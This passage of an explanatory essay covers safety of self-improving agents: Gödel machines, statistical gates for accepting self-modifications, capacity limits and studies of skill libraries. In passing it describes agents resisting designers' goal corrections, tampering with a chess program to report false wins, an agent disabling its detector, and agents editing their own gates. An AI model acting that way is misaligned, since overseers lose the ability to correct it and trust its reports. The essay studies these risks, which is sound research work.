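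People may also never read the files. One respondent in *Perspectives on continual learning* warned that agents could produce so much text that human reviewers would miss even blatant signals between them. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could inspect their results carefully, since each run produces only one prompt. That doesn't apply to an agent that writes new skills every day, and by default OpenClaw and Hermes apply such changes without waiting for approval. Other models could do much of the reading, but a reviewer also needs to know when the agent will retrieve a file and how the agent will use it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore asks that retrieval and reasoning be readable, as well as storage.

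A harmless-looking instruction can have a harmful effect. In some of Biddulph and Carroll's runs, the model that cleaned up the prompt deleted the main description of the bad strategy but left traces that still encouraged it. One remaining line, which recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", tended to make the chatbot confirm users' delusions. The cleaned prompts still produced less bad behavior than the originals. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot the odd lines. That would be harder in a large library, where the same words might have a legitimate use.

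The most serious objection is that developers may choose weight updates because they work better. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Byrnes argues that agents can't develop whole new fields through text alone, and Subramani and colleagues think he may be right about the hardest research. If open-source developers release more capable agents with unbounded updates, other companies may feel pressure to do the same.

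Text may be enough for ordinary work. In February 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that developers would solve continual learning mainly with skills and context, and that this would be clear within the year. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* adds that early choices could last, because developers who build their tools around text memories will find it hard to switch. It also suggests mixed designs that keep the most safety-critical lessons in text and put others in the weights.

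Subramani and colleagues think companies might keep agents with unbounded updates mostly in-house and release tested snapshots to the public. The companies' own researchers would then work with agents that had changed since the last test.

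## The case for keeping only changes that pass a proof or a statistical test

A company could also let its agents keep only changes that pass a strict test. On this view, it matters less whether people can read a change if good evidence shows that the new version is better than the old one. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, the proof-based design that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after. Researchers have since replaced the proof with statistical tests, which makes the idea practical but weakens the guarantee.

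### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the initial program deals with the outside world, perhaps badly, while the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, the ways the environment might behave, and the program's starting code and goal.

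The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of its life. The average is over what the environment might do. Before the machine runs a rewrite at some time $t_1$, it has to prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

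$$u(\text{run the rewrite at } t_1) > u(\text{keep the current code at } t_1).$$

The machine only has to prove which side is larger, without calculating either, and that can be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine may take a moment and save time for as long as the machine runs.

One such proof also covers later rewrites. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later if it kept its current code and went on searching. The left-hand side includes the value of everything the new code will do, including its own rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would earn more today but damage the proof searcher, which would then approve a disastrous change next year. The left-hand side includes that loss, so the machine could not prove the theorem unless its axioms were wrong.

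Schmidhuber calls the resulting rewrites globally optimal, but he means only that running one now is better than waiting for another, given the machine's goal, axioms and way of searching. A much better program might still exist that the machine would never find.

The Gödel machine also rejects any change it can't prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Other statements have proofs that take more time or memory than the machine has. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a similar limit applies to any gate that always reaches a decision. Across all possible programs, such a gate can't both reject every change that fails to help and accept every change that helps. The Gödel machine does the first, so it misses some changes that would help.

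Schmidhuber replies that people can't prove unprovable statements either. That is true, but people also keep changes they have tried and found useful, without proof. His earlier "success-story algorithm" worked this way, undoing past changes that hadn't led to faster reward.

He also expected automated proof search to keep improving, and it has. The axioms are now the bigger obstacle. Proving that a new skill will help an agent deploy websites would require a true formal description of the servers, the users and the language model itself, which nobody has.

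### When an agent keeps its original goal

A Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when other agents would also evaluate a new utility function using the old one. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets the agent enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

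Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it values each step at 0.9 times the step before, so a constant score of 1 is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ in total. Playing well would earn 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well, and its moves would earn only 0.1 per step, for a total of 1.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of changing the goal | Value of keeping it |
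|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming it will keep playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current goal, knowing that the change will affect how it plays | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might accidentally change its goal or damage its own code. The realistic agent leaves its goal unchanged. The Gödel machine is realistic in this sense because its target theorem uses the current utility function and accounts for everything the new code will do.

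Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its goal, every policy it later adopts will be equally good for that goal in the situations it reaches. Adopting a worse policy would have a lower value, so the agent would choose a different action. The proof assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with a chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

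Keeping the original goal is desirable only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goal. If the designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it will have an incentive to stop learning. The proof therefore protects against accidental drift but makes deliberate correction harder.

### A budget for mistakes

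Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a test on a sample of tasks. The current version and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the candidate has to win by more than chance could easily explain. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. Freeze both versions, the scoring rule and the way of drawing tasks.
2. Reserve part of a fixed error budget before looking at any results.
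3. Compare the two versions on newly drawn tasks.
4. Adopt the candidate if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved amount, and otherwise keep the current version.
5. Count the reserved amount as spent either way.

Let $\alpha_k$ be the largest acceptable chance of wrongly adopting a candidate on attempt $k$, and let $\delta$ be the whole budget. The chance of making at least one mistake is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

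$$P(\text{at least one wrong adoption}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \cdots \le \delta.$$

An adoption is wrong if the candidate's true average score is no higher than the current version's. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every adopted change raises the true average score. This holds however the system chooses its candidates, as long as each test is valid given everything that came before and the objective stays the same.

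Suppose the total budget is 5%. The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, with each share half the one before, so the total never exceeds 5%. On each task, subtract the current version's score from the candidate's, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such numbers is likely to be from its true value. With an average difference of $\bar X$ over $n$ tasks, the system can adopt the candidate if

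$$\bar X > \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad n > \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{\bar X^2}.$$

For an observed gain of 0.05, this becomes $n > 800 \ln(1/\alpha_k)$, so the first attempt needs about 2,950 tasks and the tenth about 7,940. The Mendel Gödel Machine also led the Huxley system by 0.05 on SWE-bench, but on only 60 tasks.

Halving is not the only way to divide the budget. Wu and colleagues also suggest giving attempt $k$ a share of $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, which adds up to the same total but shrinks more slowly:

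| Attempt | Share if each is half the last | Tasks needed | Share under $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,950 | 2.5% | 2,950 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 3,510 | 0.83% | 3,830 |
| 10 | 0.0049% | 7,940 | 0.045% | 6,160 |
| 100 | about $4 \times 10^{-30}$% | 57,850 | 0.0005% | 9,770 |

These figures are for an observed gain of 0.05. A candidate whose true gain is 0.05 will show a smaller gain about half the time and fail. Under a bound from Wu and colleagues, giving it at least a 90% chance of passing requires about 9,460 tasks on the first attempt and 17,430 on the tenth with the halving schedule. A gain half as large requires four times as many tasks. Other tests can use fewer, but all of them need many tasks to confirm a small improvement.

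Because the shares have to shrink, the system may eventually stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that it will almost surely adopt only finitely many changes if every attempt uses at most a fixed number of yes-or-no observations. We can't tell from this result when the system will stop. With 512 observations per attempt, their limit on the expected number of adoptions is $2^{512}$ times the budget. The system can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence on later attempts.

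*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states the general aim as two conditions. The risks of all the changes must add up to a finite total, and the chances of accepting good changes must add up to an infinite one. A gate that accepts only changes with a correct proof of safety meets the first condition, because it never accepts an unsafe change. It can still fail the second if it runs out of changes it can prove safe.

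### What the budget buys in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a small numerical problem, where a program adjusted how finely it approximated integrals. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that didn't help, and the average final success rate was 75.8%. With the gate, none of the runs did, and the average final success rate was 77.7%, but the comparisons took about nine times as much computation.

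A simpler gate, which allowed a 5% chance of error on every attempt with no overall error budget, also made no mistakes and cost slightly less. On a stricter version of the problem, even the ungated program made no mistakes, so both gates only added cost.

In simulations with weak improvements, the overall budget did harm. The budgeted gate adopted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the simpler gate. The budgeted gate made fewer mistakes, but nearly all the mistakes it avoided were adopting changes that had no effect.

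The team also tested a real learning system, an image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws where its parent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where its parent was right. The gate adopted it, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher than its parent during development, but its counts on the test draws were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. The procedure can therefore run on a real model, but two attempts are too few to show how often it makes mistakes over a long series.

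The paper's revised 2026 text no longer describes several of the original learning results as certified improvements, because the plotted bounds didn't support that claim. In two of those cases, the average gains were positive but the lower bounds were below zero.

A gate can only choose among changes that something else proposes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) makes this point about a design that freezes the underlying model and gates changes to a small add-on and the surrounding software. The system also needs ways to find better answers, such as generating several attempts and writing its own tests to reproduce a bug. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the full set of these mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another.

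### Allowing some bad updates

With Hoeffding's test, the number of tasks must be fixed in advance, because a tester who keeps adding tasks until the result looks good will too often accept a candidate that is no better. *PACE* (2026) avoids this problem by treating the comparison as a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each task that the candidate will beat the current version, skipping ties. If the candidate is no better, the money isn't expected to grow, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore stop testing and accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

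If the gate bets half its money each time, eight straight wins turn 1 unit into about 25.6, which is enough to keep the change. But *PACE* limits the chance of error only for each individual decision. With a 5% limit per test, the chance of keeping at least one of 20 useless candidates can reach 64% if the tests are independent. The paper also tried a stricter variant, which was so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

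Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, look for a compromise. Their gate, TRUST, doesn't try to prevent every mistake. It limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that reduce the true score by a set amount $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\text{FER}_\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{accepted updates that lose at least } \varepsilon}{\max(1,\ \text{all accepted updates})}\right] \le q.$$

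TRUST also uses bets, but it bets against the claim that the candidate is worse by at least $\varepsilon$. Each round uses part of the budget $q$, and every accepted update makes later tests easier to pass. With a budget of 30% over 30 rounds, an equal share is 1% per round. If the system has accepted four updates, it can multiply that share by five and test the next candidate at the 5% level. A language model assigns more of the budget to candidates it rates as promising. If those ratings are wrong, the system may miss improvements, but the limit on the false evolution rate still holds.

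In the experiments, agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two models. These are averages over the six combinations:

| Gate | Gain in percentage points | Accepted updates that didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher validation score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

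Of the two gates with a budget for the whole run, both based on the Statistical Gödel Machine, one never accepted an update and the other accepted only three across all its runs. The validation sets had only 200 tasks. With that many tasks, Hoeffding's test at the 2.5% level in the earlier example would need an observed gain of about 0.19.

TRUST made far fewer mistakes than the gate that accepted any higher score, but it ended only about 1.2 points ahead on average and finished behind in two of the six settings. Many of the bad updates evidently did little lasting damage. TRUST's main advantage was steadiness, as its largest drop during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the other gate. But it accepted only 11% to 21% of the candidates that would have helped.

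The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The experiments used $q = 30\%$ and $\varepsilon = 10$ points, so the theorem would allow nearly a third of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more. It doesn't count smaller losses. It also assumes the developer has corrected enough for reusing the same validation tasks, and Gao, Qi and Cui don't show how to calculate the right correction from data.

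### The capacity theorem

Even a system that tests every change can go wrong if it keeps expanding the range of rules it can learn, because with enough flexibility it can find a rule that fits any set of examples but is wrong about new ones. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves exactly when a guarantee against this is possible.

Their theorem is about predictors, rules that assign one of two labels to each input. VC dimension, the usual measure of how flexible a set of predictors is, is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. For example, suppose a system labels numbers by the sign of a polynomial. Straight lines can label any two numbers in every possible way, but not three, because a line changes sign at most once. Raising the polynomial's degree by one raises the VC dimension by one.

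A set of predictors is learnable if some number of examples is enough, whatever their source, to find a predictor close to the best one in the set with high probability. Let $G$ be the set of all predictors the system could reach through its own changes. The theorem is that $G$ is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

One direction of the proof uses a standard result. If the VC dimension is at most $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured error of every predictor in $G$ is within

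$$e = c\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

of its true error, where $m$ is the number of examples and $c$ is a constant. Write $R$ for true error and $\hat R$ for measured error. Let $\hat h$ be the predictor with the lowest measured error and $h^*$ the one with the lowest true error. Then

$$R(\hat h) \le \hat R(\hat h) + e \le \hat R(h^*) + e \le R(h^*) + 2e.$$

With enough examples $e$ becomes as small as anyone likes, so the learner gets close to the best predictor.

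Conversely, if the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is always enough. For any $m$, there are $2m$ inputs that $G$ can label in every possible way. Suppose each label is set by a coin flip. A learner given $m$ examples sees the labels of at most half the inputs and can only guess the rest, so on average it is wrong on at least a quarter of all the inputs. Yet some predictor in $G$ labels every input correctly.

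The limit has to apply to everything the system could reach, taken together, not just to each version separately. A set with one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but the union of infinitely many such sets can have an infinite VC dimension.

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. The system accepts a change only if

$$\hat R_V(\text{new}) \le \hat R_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

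and every predictor the new version could learn belongs to a set, fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most $K(m)$. Here $\hat R_V$ is the error on a separate validation set, $\varepsilon_V$ is the most that this measurement is likely to be off for any predictor in the fixed set, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. Both measurements could be off by $\varepsilon_V$ in the unhelpful direction, so the rule subtracts it twice. If $\varepsilon_V$ is 2 percentage points and $\tau$ is 1, the measured error has to fall by at least 5 points, and the true error then falls by at least 1.

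Under this rule, the system can reuse the same validation set any number of times without its tests getting stricter, because $\varepsilon_V$ covers every predictor in the fixed set at once. But it can accept only a limited number of changes under any one cap. If the true error starts at 40% and the best predictor under the cap has an error of 10%, then with $\tau$ at 1 percentage point the system can accept at most 30 changes. To improve it further, its developers need more data and a higher cap.

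Wang and colleagues accept that very large neural networks often predict well even when worst-case theory offers no guarantee. They argue that a system that keeps making itself more flexible can't rely on any general guarantee, not that flexible models fail. A cap on flexibility may also be too loose to help. An agent with a fixed model and one text file of at most 40,000 bytes can take only finitely many forms, which limits its VC dimension to about 320,000. That satisfies the theorem, but the guarantee would be of little use until the agent had seen hundreds of thousands of examples.

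### What the guarantees leave out

All of these gates judge changes only by the objective they are given. Schmidhuber notes that a Gödel machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 years building faster hardware from physical resources in its environment. The target theorem accounts for anyone else using those resources only if the utility function does. Wu and colleagues likewise write that their method can't repair a badly chosen objective and doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

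An average score is especially poor at detecting rare disasters. Suppose a change improves the average by 0.05 but makes an agent delete a customer's files once in every 10,000 tasks. The deletions barely affect the average, so the change could pass easily. A developer could add a separate safety test, but the agent would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a deletion to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. If the 5% error budget were instead split across a series of tests, with half going to the first and each later test getting half the previous share, a safety test that came tenth would require about 99,000 tasks.

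The tested conditions matter as much as the objective. The image classifier's certificate applies only to a pool of 49,968 images, not photographs in general. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the examples always come from the same source, but an agent that gains new abilities tends to get new kinds of work.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a fixed set of tests can even reward a system for getting worse. Suppose an agent can do 60 of 100 test tasks and 540 of 900 others. If each of ten updates lets it do one more test task but five fewer of the others, its test score rises from 60% to 70% while its overall success rate falls from 60% to 56%. Drawing new tasks from all 1,000 would prevent this, but only if the developer can list or sample everything the agent will be asked to do.

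A capacity cap limits how many different rules a system can learn, but it doesn't limit harm either, because a single simple rule can be very harmful. For example, an agent that approves every payment, including fraudulent ones, has a VC dimension of zero.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin responded to part of this problem in a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They argue that developers should test a system's current behavior and also check whether people can still correct it after it changes itself. One such check would give the system a fixed set of corrections and measure how well it applies them to new cases. The system would reject any change that reduced this ability too much.

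The paper's evidence is a small experiment in which a classifier kept training past a set limit. Its accuracy stayed at about 92%, but the benefit from a fixed set of corrections fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044. The reported spreads were 0.0039 and 0.0033, so the difference is only suggestive. The proposal addresses the problem with the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, which keep their goals by resisting correction, but it still depends on people noticing what needs correcting.

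The gate also needs protection, because an agent that can edit its own gate could disable it, much as agent 114 disabled its detector. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data and the error budget where the agent can't change them. Wang and colleagues say that a gate must either stay fixed or accept only changes to itself that preserve the same limits, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of who checks the gate. In theory, the Gödel machine doesn't need such a barrier, because it must prove that a change to its own proof searcher is useful before making it. The statistical versions can't provide that proof, so people have to approve any change to the gate and prevent the agent from changing it.

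## Do retained methods add up to growing ability?

An agent's library of methods can grow for a long time without the agent getting better at anything, a problem researchers ran into decades before language models. But people who want open-ended systems hope that the methods a system keeps will make it steadily more capable, and many people who worry about safety expect the same.

### Two early warnings

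Lenat's EURISKO, the program that could edit its own rules of thumb, had one famous success. It designed fleets that won a national space war game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat, who weeded its results by hand, gave himself about 60% of the credit.

EURISKO gave each rule a worth score, which rose when the rule contributed to something valuable. One of the first rules it invented soon had almost the highest possible score, though it had contributed nothing. Lenat eventually found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

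EURISKO also produced fewer inventions over time. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained a similar stall in AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring mathematics. AM invented concepts by making small changes to pieces of code. Many of these changes were meaningful while the code was short, but fewer were as the concepts became more elaborate. Lenat then turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had come to think that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much by itself.

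In 1988, the computer scientist Steven Minton described another way to stall, known as the utility problem. The planning program he worked on, PRODIGY, learned rules from its own solutions about which options to try. A rule could save a lot of searching, but the program had to keep checking whether each rule applied. Minton measured a rule's value as

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average savings} \times \text{how often it applies}) - \text{average cost of checking it}.$$

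Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to check and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies. If it applies at one step in 20, it saves an average of 5 milliseconds per step and is worth keeping. If it applies at one step in 100, it saves an average of 1 millisecond per step but takes 2 to check. A thousand rules like that would slow the program by a second per step, even if each gives correct advice. Minton's program therefore estimated each rule's utility and dropped the ones that took more time to check than they saved.

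Current agents avoid most of this overhead by loading skills in stages. But as in the earlier search example, enough unhelpful methods can still cancel out what the useful ones save.

### Inventing a method and using it again

AI systems can clearly invent. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. *Quanta Magazine* covered them in "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture" (December 2026). But a system can solve a problem like this without keeping anything that it uses on the next one.

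Reuse is easy to count in mathematics written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Lean Census* (2026) compares AI-generated Lean code with Mathlib, the large reference library. In the collections Atlas and CSLib Frontier, half or more of the text is in definitions and lemmas (intermediate results) that the rest of the collection uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib. Most of these single-use pieces form chains in which each lemma serves only the next step, so they divide one proof into parts but provide nothing for other proofs to reuse. Among pieces used at least once, however, the share used two or more times is within Mathlib's normal range in every collection except Atlas.

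Systems designed to build libraries have had the same trouble. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas for later proofs, and TroVE saves small functions for later questions. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that neither system directly reuses what it saves, despite the accuracy gains reported for both. Tests that removed parts of the systems suggested that indirect reuse, such as adapting an old lemma, couldn't fully explain the gains either. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined LEGO-Prover more closely, counting a lemma as reused if it appeared in more than one solution. It concluded that the lemmas are too specific to help with other problems.

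A higher score is weak evidence that a library of saved methods works, because building the library usually involves more attempts and computation, which can raise the score even if the agent never opens a saved file.

### Two libraries that helped

*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the better evidence of a real gain. It describes an agent that taught itself traffic simulation. One part of the agent looks for gaps in its library and proposes a task, a second attempts the task in the simulator, and a third checks the evidence and can send the work back. After about 80 hours, the library had grown from 5 skills to 150, and its background knowledge from 10 pages to 153.

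The researchers then froze the library and gave it to three other models for two sets of 40 new tasks. A separate session of Claude Opus 5 judged each result and reran the simulations. These are the numbers of tasks that two of the models solved in the easier set:

| Version of the agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 34 | 13 |
| SimSkill's working procedure, empty library | 34 | 16 |
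| Procedure and knowledge pages | 35 | 19 |
| Procedure and skills | 37 | 20 |
| Procedure, pages and skills | 38 | 23 |

The paper reports a 25-point gain for Qwen, which amounts to ten extra tasks. Three of those came from the working procedure and seven from the library. On the harder set, DeepSeek solved 27 tasks, up from 19, and Qwen solved 2, up from none. The third model, GLM-5.2, solved one fewer task with SimSkill on the easier set and the same number on the harder one.

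This is better evidence than most, because the tasks were new and the empty-library version shows what the stored material contributed. But Claude Opus 5, which was not one of the three tested models, built most of the library, so the gains may come partly from transferring one model's knowledge to another. The team also tested only the finished library, so it is unclear whether it was still improving in the 80th hour or had stopped in the 10th. Liu and colleagues list tests of successive versions as future work.

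PILOT, the system described in *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), did write its own library. It pairs a worker with a supervisor that runs on the same model, can redirect the worker during a task, and saves useful procedures as it goes. PILOT went through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and then repeated all of them 20 times. The agents never saw their test results, but after each sweep the experimenters kept new skills and notes only from runs that had passed.

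The pass rate peaked at 80.9% with both models, up from 66.3% with GLM-5.1 and 68.5% with Kimi-K2.6. The library grew by 21 skills in one case and 31 in the other, and by the end the agents wrote over 40% less text per task.

Taking the best of 21 sweeps favors any system whose scores vary by chance. That probably isn't the main reason for PILOT's gains, because the agent Pi gained only 2.3 points by the same measure, with the same model and the same rule for keeping skills. The starting points are a bigger concern. In the paper's other experiment, where every task began with a fresh setup, PILOT scored 71.9% and 71.3% on these tasks with the same two models. Measured from those scores, the gains are 9.0 and 9.6 points.

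PILOT also practiced on the tasks it was later tested on. A skill saved from a successful run may contain what is needed to pass that same task again, and the experiment can't distinguish this from learning that would carry over to new tasks. Both models reached their best scores by the 14th repeat and didn't beat them in later repeats.

### Skills that models write or rewrite without feedback

Models do much worse when nothing tests what they write. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity, along with skills that people had prepared for that kind of work. Those skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. With three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills first:

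| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Skills prepared by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier version of the benchmark in which the average loss was only 1.3 points, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on the setup.

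The researchers read some of the runs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In another case, a skill listed the measurements in a 3D scan as millimeters, and the agent relied on it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimeters as well. The clearest success was suspicious because the skill listed the exact page elements the test would check.

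The agents in *SkillsBench* had to write the skills before solving the task, so the result shows how well a model can write a manual from general knowledge, whereas a self-extending system is supposed to learn from its own attempts. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a similar test for investment management, also found that self-written skills usually weren't enough. It notes that they might do better if the agent kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks, but it did not test this.

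Automatically written skills can work better than skills people prepare. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts from a generic skill and repeatedly optimizes it. On SkillsBench, the pass rate was 60.7% with the system's skills, 56.4% with skills people prepared, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the agent simply wrote for itself. With the system's self-improvement turned off, the pass rate was 55.9%.

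An agent also has to maintain its skills. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, thirty times in a row. The models saw no tasks, results or ratings. Each model then used the skills it had rewritten.

Every model got worse on all three benchmarks. On SkillsBench the average loss was 14.6 points, and about half of it came with the first rewrite. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about what the models scored with no skill. On medical calculations it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% they scored with no skill.

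The researchers checked what the skills had lost by having each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They split the expert's skill into items, such as steps and commands, and counted how many of the ten contained each item. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten had survived, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. The models had mostly dropped what only the expert knew and kept what they would have written anyway.

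On SkillsBench, Guo and colleagues then recovered 8.8 points by restoring the lost items that no model-written version contained, twice as much as they recovered by restoring the other lost items. In a separate test, they used the original skills, marked the items only the expert had supplied, and told the agent to follow those closely. This raised the average pass rate by 4.8 points over the unmarked originals.

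Thirty blind rewrites are harsher than ordinary use. Guo and colleagues point out that Hermes edits skills without a test by default. But it usually edits them after a task or a user's correction, which provides some feedback. Methods that an agent discovers by itself are still at risk. If an agent learns after a dozen failures that two services must restart in a particular order, a later cleanup could easily remove that detail because a generic deployment guide is unlikely to include it.

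### Gaining one ability and losing another

Even a change that works can damage something the agent could already do. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call this capability erosion. Write $R_t$ for everything the agent has kept after stage $t$, and $L_{\text{old}}$ for its average loss on tasks from earlier stages. Erosion occurs when

$$L_{\text{old}}(R_t) > L_{\text{old}}(R_{t-1}).$$

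They also derive how it happens in the weights. Suppose the weights are already at a best point for the old tasks, and the agent takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g$, the gradient of the new task's loss. The loss on the old tasks then rises by approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g,$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. Take two weights, the first with a curvature of 4 and the second with 0. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $g = (1, 1)$, the old loss rises by 0.02, all because of the first weight. A step that changes only the second weight costs nothing. Training can therefore reduce forgetting by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The formula assumes tiny steps, so for text files and workflows it is only an analogy.

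The largest effect in the experiments involved workflows, the sequences of steps an agent follows. The agents started with a workflow that suited simple customer-service tasks, and a model then revised it repeatedly after failures on complex ones, often by adding another validation step. Each added step made sense for the failure that prompted it, but together they led the agents to reject valid actions and give up on tasks they could have finished. After the revisions, these agents solved 41.8% of the simple tasks, compared with 52.8% for agents whose revisions had to preserve the original workflow's main behaviors. The latter group also did better on the complex tasks (33.4% compared with 23.9%).

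The evidence for skills is much weaker. The agents studied algebra, then geometry, then number theory. Their skill library had limited space and deleted the least-used skills when full. Merging similar skills and protecting useful old ones improved the final scores by only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The biggest improvements were in number theory, the subject the agents had just learned, so preventing forgetting can't have caused them.

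Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, tracked gains and losses decision by decision. They used Gomoku, a board game in which five stones in a row win, because a program can list the good moves in any position. Three kinds of self-extending system, all using the same model, learned to play against the same opponents. All three accumulated material, changed their behavior and improved on at least one measure, but each failed in a different way.

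Reflexion, which saves written notes about its games, chose a good move slightly more often with its notes than without. That share is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{good move}) = P(\text{legal move}) \times P(\text{good move} \mid \text{legal move}).$$

Without notes, about half of the agent's moves landed on occupied points. For example, if legal moves rise from 50% to 70% of all moves while the share of good moves among them falls from 16% to 14%, good moves still rise from 8.0% to 9.8% of all moves. The researchers found this pattern in the larger of their two sets of positions, so the notes helped the agent follow the rules but not play better within them.

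Voyager learned seven skills and wrote a script to choose among them. The skills could detect a winning move, but the script checked whether Voyager had to block the opponent before looking for a win. In each of 20 games against the strongest opponent, Voyager reached a position where it could win immediately, blocked instead, and lost. The games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are closer to four observations than 20.

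The Darwin Gödel Machine, here rewriting the code of a Gomoku player, made real progress and then lost it. The researchers tested its versions on 1,756 positions and in 20 games against the strongest opponent:

| Version | Positions with a good move | Gained or lost since the version above | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.7% | | 20 |
| 3 | 70.5% | 522 gained, 139 lost | 19 |
| 5 | 64.6% | 103 lost | 9 |
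| 6 | 63.0% | 29 lost | 0 |
| 7 | 63.0% | 1 gained | 0 |

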